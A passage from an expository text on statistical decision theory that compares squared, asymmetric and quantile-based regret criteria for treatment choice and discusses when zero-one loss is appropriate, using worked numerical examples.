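Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, keep regret but change how they average it, because they think that minimising average regret makes choices too sensitive to chance. In their example, a treatment gives +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, while the current practice gives 0. A trial finds 100 successes and 99 failures. The average outcome is positive, so minimising average regret means treating everyone. If one success had been a failure, the same rule would treat no one.

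Kitagawa and colleagues minimise the expected square of regret instead, which equals the square of the average regret plus its variance. Under this criterion, it is usually best to treat only part of the population. Let $\tau$ be the unknown effect of the treatment and $f$ the fraction of people who receive it. Regret is $\tau(1-f)$ if the treatment helps and $|\tau| f$ if it harms. The fraction with the lowest posterior expected squared regret is

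$$f = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau^2\,\mathbf{1}(\tau > 0) \mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[\tau^2 \mid x]} .$$

If the treatment would help or harm by the same amount, this is the posterior probability that it helps. For the trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, the minimax version of the rule treats 54% of the population, and with one success fewer it treats 46%.

The cautious rule has a cost. Suppose the true effect is 1 and a planner has one observation with a standard deviation of 1.

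| Measure | Treat everyone if the observation is positive | Minimax rule for squared regret |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| Standard deviation of regret | 0.365 | 0.270 |
| Average squared regret | 0.159 | 0.113 |

The first rule has a 16% chance of the largest possible regret, 1. The second rule's regret is above 0.95 only 1.4% of the time, but its average regret is almost a third higher. If the payoffs are already utilities, the planner has no further reason to accept the higher average. Kitagawa and colleagues point out that their criterion matches a form of regret aversion in Hayashi's theory, so it suits someone who minds large regrets more than in proportion to their size.

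Squared regret also brings back Chernoff's objection, even with a prior. Suppose state 1 has probability 0.45 in the example with A, B and C, and the person must choose one option outright. The expected payoffs of A, B and C are 5.5, 3.8 and 5.4. With only A and B available, their expected squared regrets are 16.2 and 35.2, so the person picks A. With C added, the expected squared regrets are 64.8 for A, 51.4 for B and 55 for C, so the person picks B, which has the lowest expected payoff. The choice changes because C raises the best payoff available in state 1, which increases the regrets of A and B there by the same amount but increases A's squared regret by more.

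Treating 54% of people also makes more sense for a whole population than for one patient. A health service that splits its patients is sure to treat some of them well. A doctor with one patient would have to draw lots, which wouldn't protect the patient from a large regret, because the patient would get either the full benefit or none.

### Asymmetric regret

Some decision makers think it worse to adopt a bad treatment than to miss a good one. Tetenov studied criteria that reflect this view in 2012. A simple one multiplies the regret from wrongly adopting the new treatment by a factor $K$ and leaves the regret from wrongly rejecting it unchanged.

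The factor shows how cautious a significance test is. A one-sided 5% test has a worst-case expected regret of about 0.84 standard errors when the new treatment is better, and about 0.0082 when it is worse. Someone who multiplies the second figure by $K$ and minimises the larger of the two would use this test only if $K$ were about 100. Under the two-point loss described earlier, which ignores the size of the effect, the factor was 19. The test looks more cautious under regret because most of its wrong adoptions happen when the new treatment is only slightly worse, where they do little harm.

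With two options, asymmetric regret can be written as an ordinary utility in which every loss relative to the current treatment counts $K$ times. The rule that Ades and colleagues proposed for medical committees compares a treatment with its reference in this way, with $K = 2$. Choosing this way is consistent with expected utility, but the utilities depend on which treatment came first. This dependence may be right if a failed new drug would make patients distrust doctors, and the committee could then include that harm in the payoffs. Without such a harm, Claxton's objection to significance tests also applies to asymmetric regret.

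### Quantiles instead of averages

A planner may also care about a quantile of the outcomes rather than their average. Guggenberger and colleagues mention job-training programmes intended to raise the lowest earnings, and cancer treatments where the shortest survival times matter most. They show that every rule can be minimax regret when a trial includes both treatments. A similar result holds when a new treatment is tested against a known one. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the planner knows the relevant quantile under the current treatment, $q$. If $q$ is above 1/2, the minimax-regret choice is never to adopt the new treatment, whatever the trial finds. If $q$ is below 1/2, always adopting it is minimax regret. If $q$ is exactly 1/2, every rule is minimax regret.

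The cause is again that a quantile can jump when the outcomes barely change. Never adopting the new treatment gives a regret of at most $1 - q$, and always adopting it gives a regret of at most $q$. Using the data does not lower the smaller of these two limits, so minimizing the maximum regret leads the planner to ignore the data, as Wald's rule does, even though it avoids this problem when the planner compares averages.

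An advantage of quantiles, which Manski pointed out in 1988, is that a person who chooses the option with the highest median needs to know only the order of the outcomes. Regret loses this advantage because it is a difference between two quantiles. Suppose the existing treatment's median outcome is known to be 0.6 and the new treatment's could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Minimax regret then rejects the new treatment. If the planner records the square of each outcome instead, the order stays the same but the known median becomes 0.36, and minimax regret adopts the new treatment. A planner who wants to use only the order of the outcomes should therefore not measure regret in outcomes.

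### The case for zero-one loss

Zero-one loss fits best when the person wants to know which of several hypotheses is true. Manski recalls that in 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo contrasted astronomers, who want to understand a system they cannot change, with planners, who want to know what will happen after they intervene. An astronomer who has to say which of three stars a signal came from gains nothing by naming the second most likely star.

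Expected utility supports zero-one loss when the task is to name which of three stars is the source. Suppose naming the right star has a payoff of 1 and naming a wrong one has a payoff of 0. The best payoff is always 1, so regret is 0 for the right star and 1 for either wrong one. Regret is then the same as zero-one loss, and naming the most probable star minimises its expected value. The argument for regret therefore supports zero-one loss when all wrong answers are equally bad.

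Even in science, wrong answers often aren't equally bad. A geneticist who names a gene next to the right one may save colleagues most of the search. The most probable hypothesis also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If strain 1 of a virus has probability 0.4 and two variants of strain 2 have probability 0.3 each, a laboratory that must name the exact variant should say strain 1. A laboratory that must name only the strain should say strain 2, which has a total probability of 0.6. A laboratory therefore needs to settle the question before it looks for the most probable answer.

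Zero-one loss is also right when only the winner earns a prize. Someone who bets on a race at the same odds for every runner is paid only if the chosen runner finishes first. If two runners are almost identical, they split the chance of winning, and the bettor should back a third who is slower on average but less predictable, even though the same kind of pick looked foolish for a farmer buying fertiliser.

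Zero-one loss suits a contest only if the prize goes to the best option on the list. Suppose a baker enters one of two recipes in a contest. One is certain to score 10, and the other scores 12 with probability 0.45 and 5 otherwise. The first is more likely to be the better recipe, so it has the lower expected zero-one loss. It also has the lower expected regret in points. But if a rival's cake is sure to score 11, only the second recipe can win. The baker should work out each recipe's chance of beating the rival, which neither loss measures unless the payoff is first set to 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

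In the remaining case, people can rank the outcomes but can't say how far apart they are. Calculating regret requires those distances. Zero-one loss uses only which option is best in each state, so it doesn't even require comparing outcomes in different states. For example, a committee that ranks outcomes by how acceptable they are to several groups may be able to agree only on the order.

Zero-one loss still rests on a strong assumption about distances, because it treats the second-best option as no better than the worst. A committee that can only rank outcomes has no more reason to believe this than any other spacing. Ranking methods such as SUCRA use the whole order, but they assume equal spacing between ranks. Methods that use only the order within each state can produce cyclic preferences, as in the example of the farmer with three fertilisers.

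People also know more about distances than they may think. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory measures them by asking what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, a person would accept in exchange for the middle one. Often a rough answer is enough. For example, the farmer must choose between fertiliser A, worth 10 for certain, and fertiliser B, worth 11 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B has the lower expected regret only if going from 10 to 11 is worth more than two thirds as much to the farmer as going from 0 to 10. The farmer could judge whether it is without putting a number on any of these harvests.
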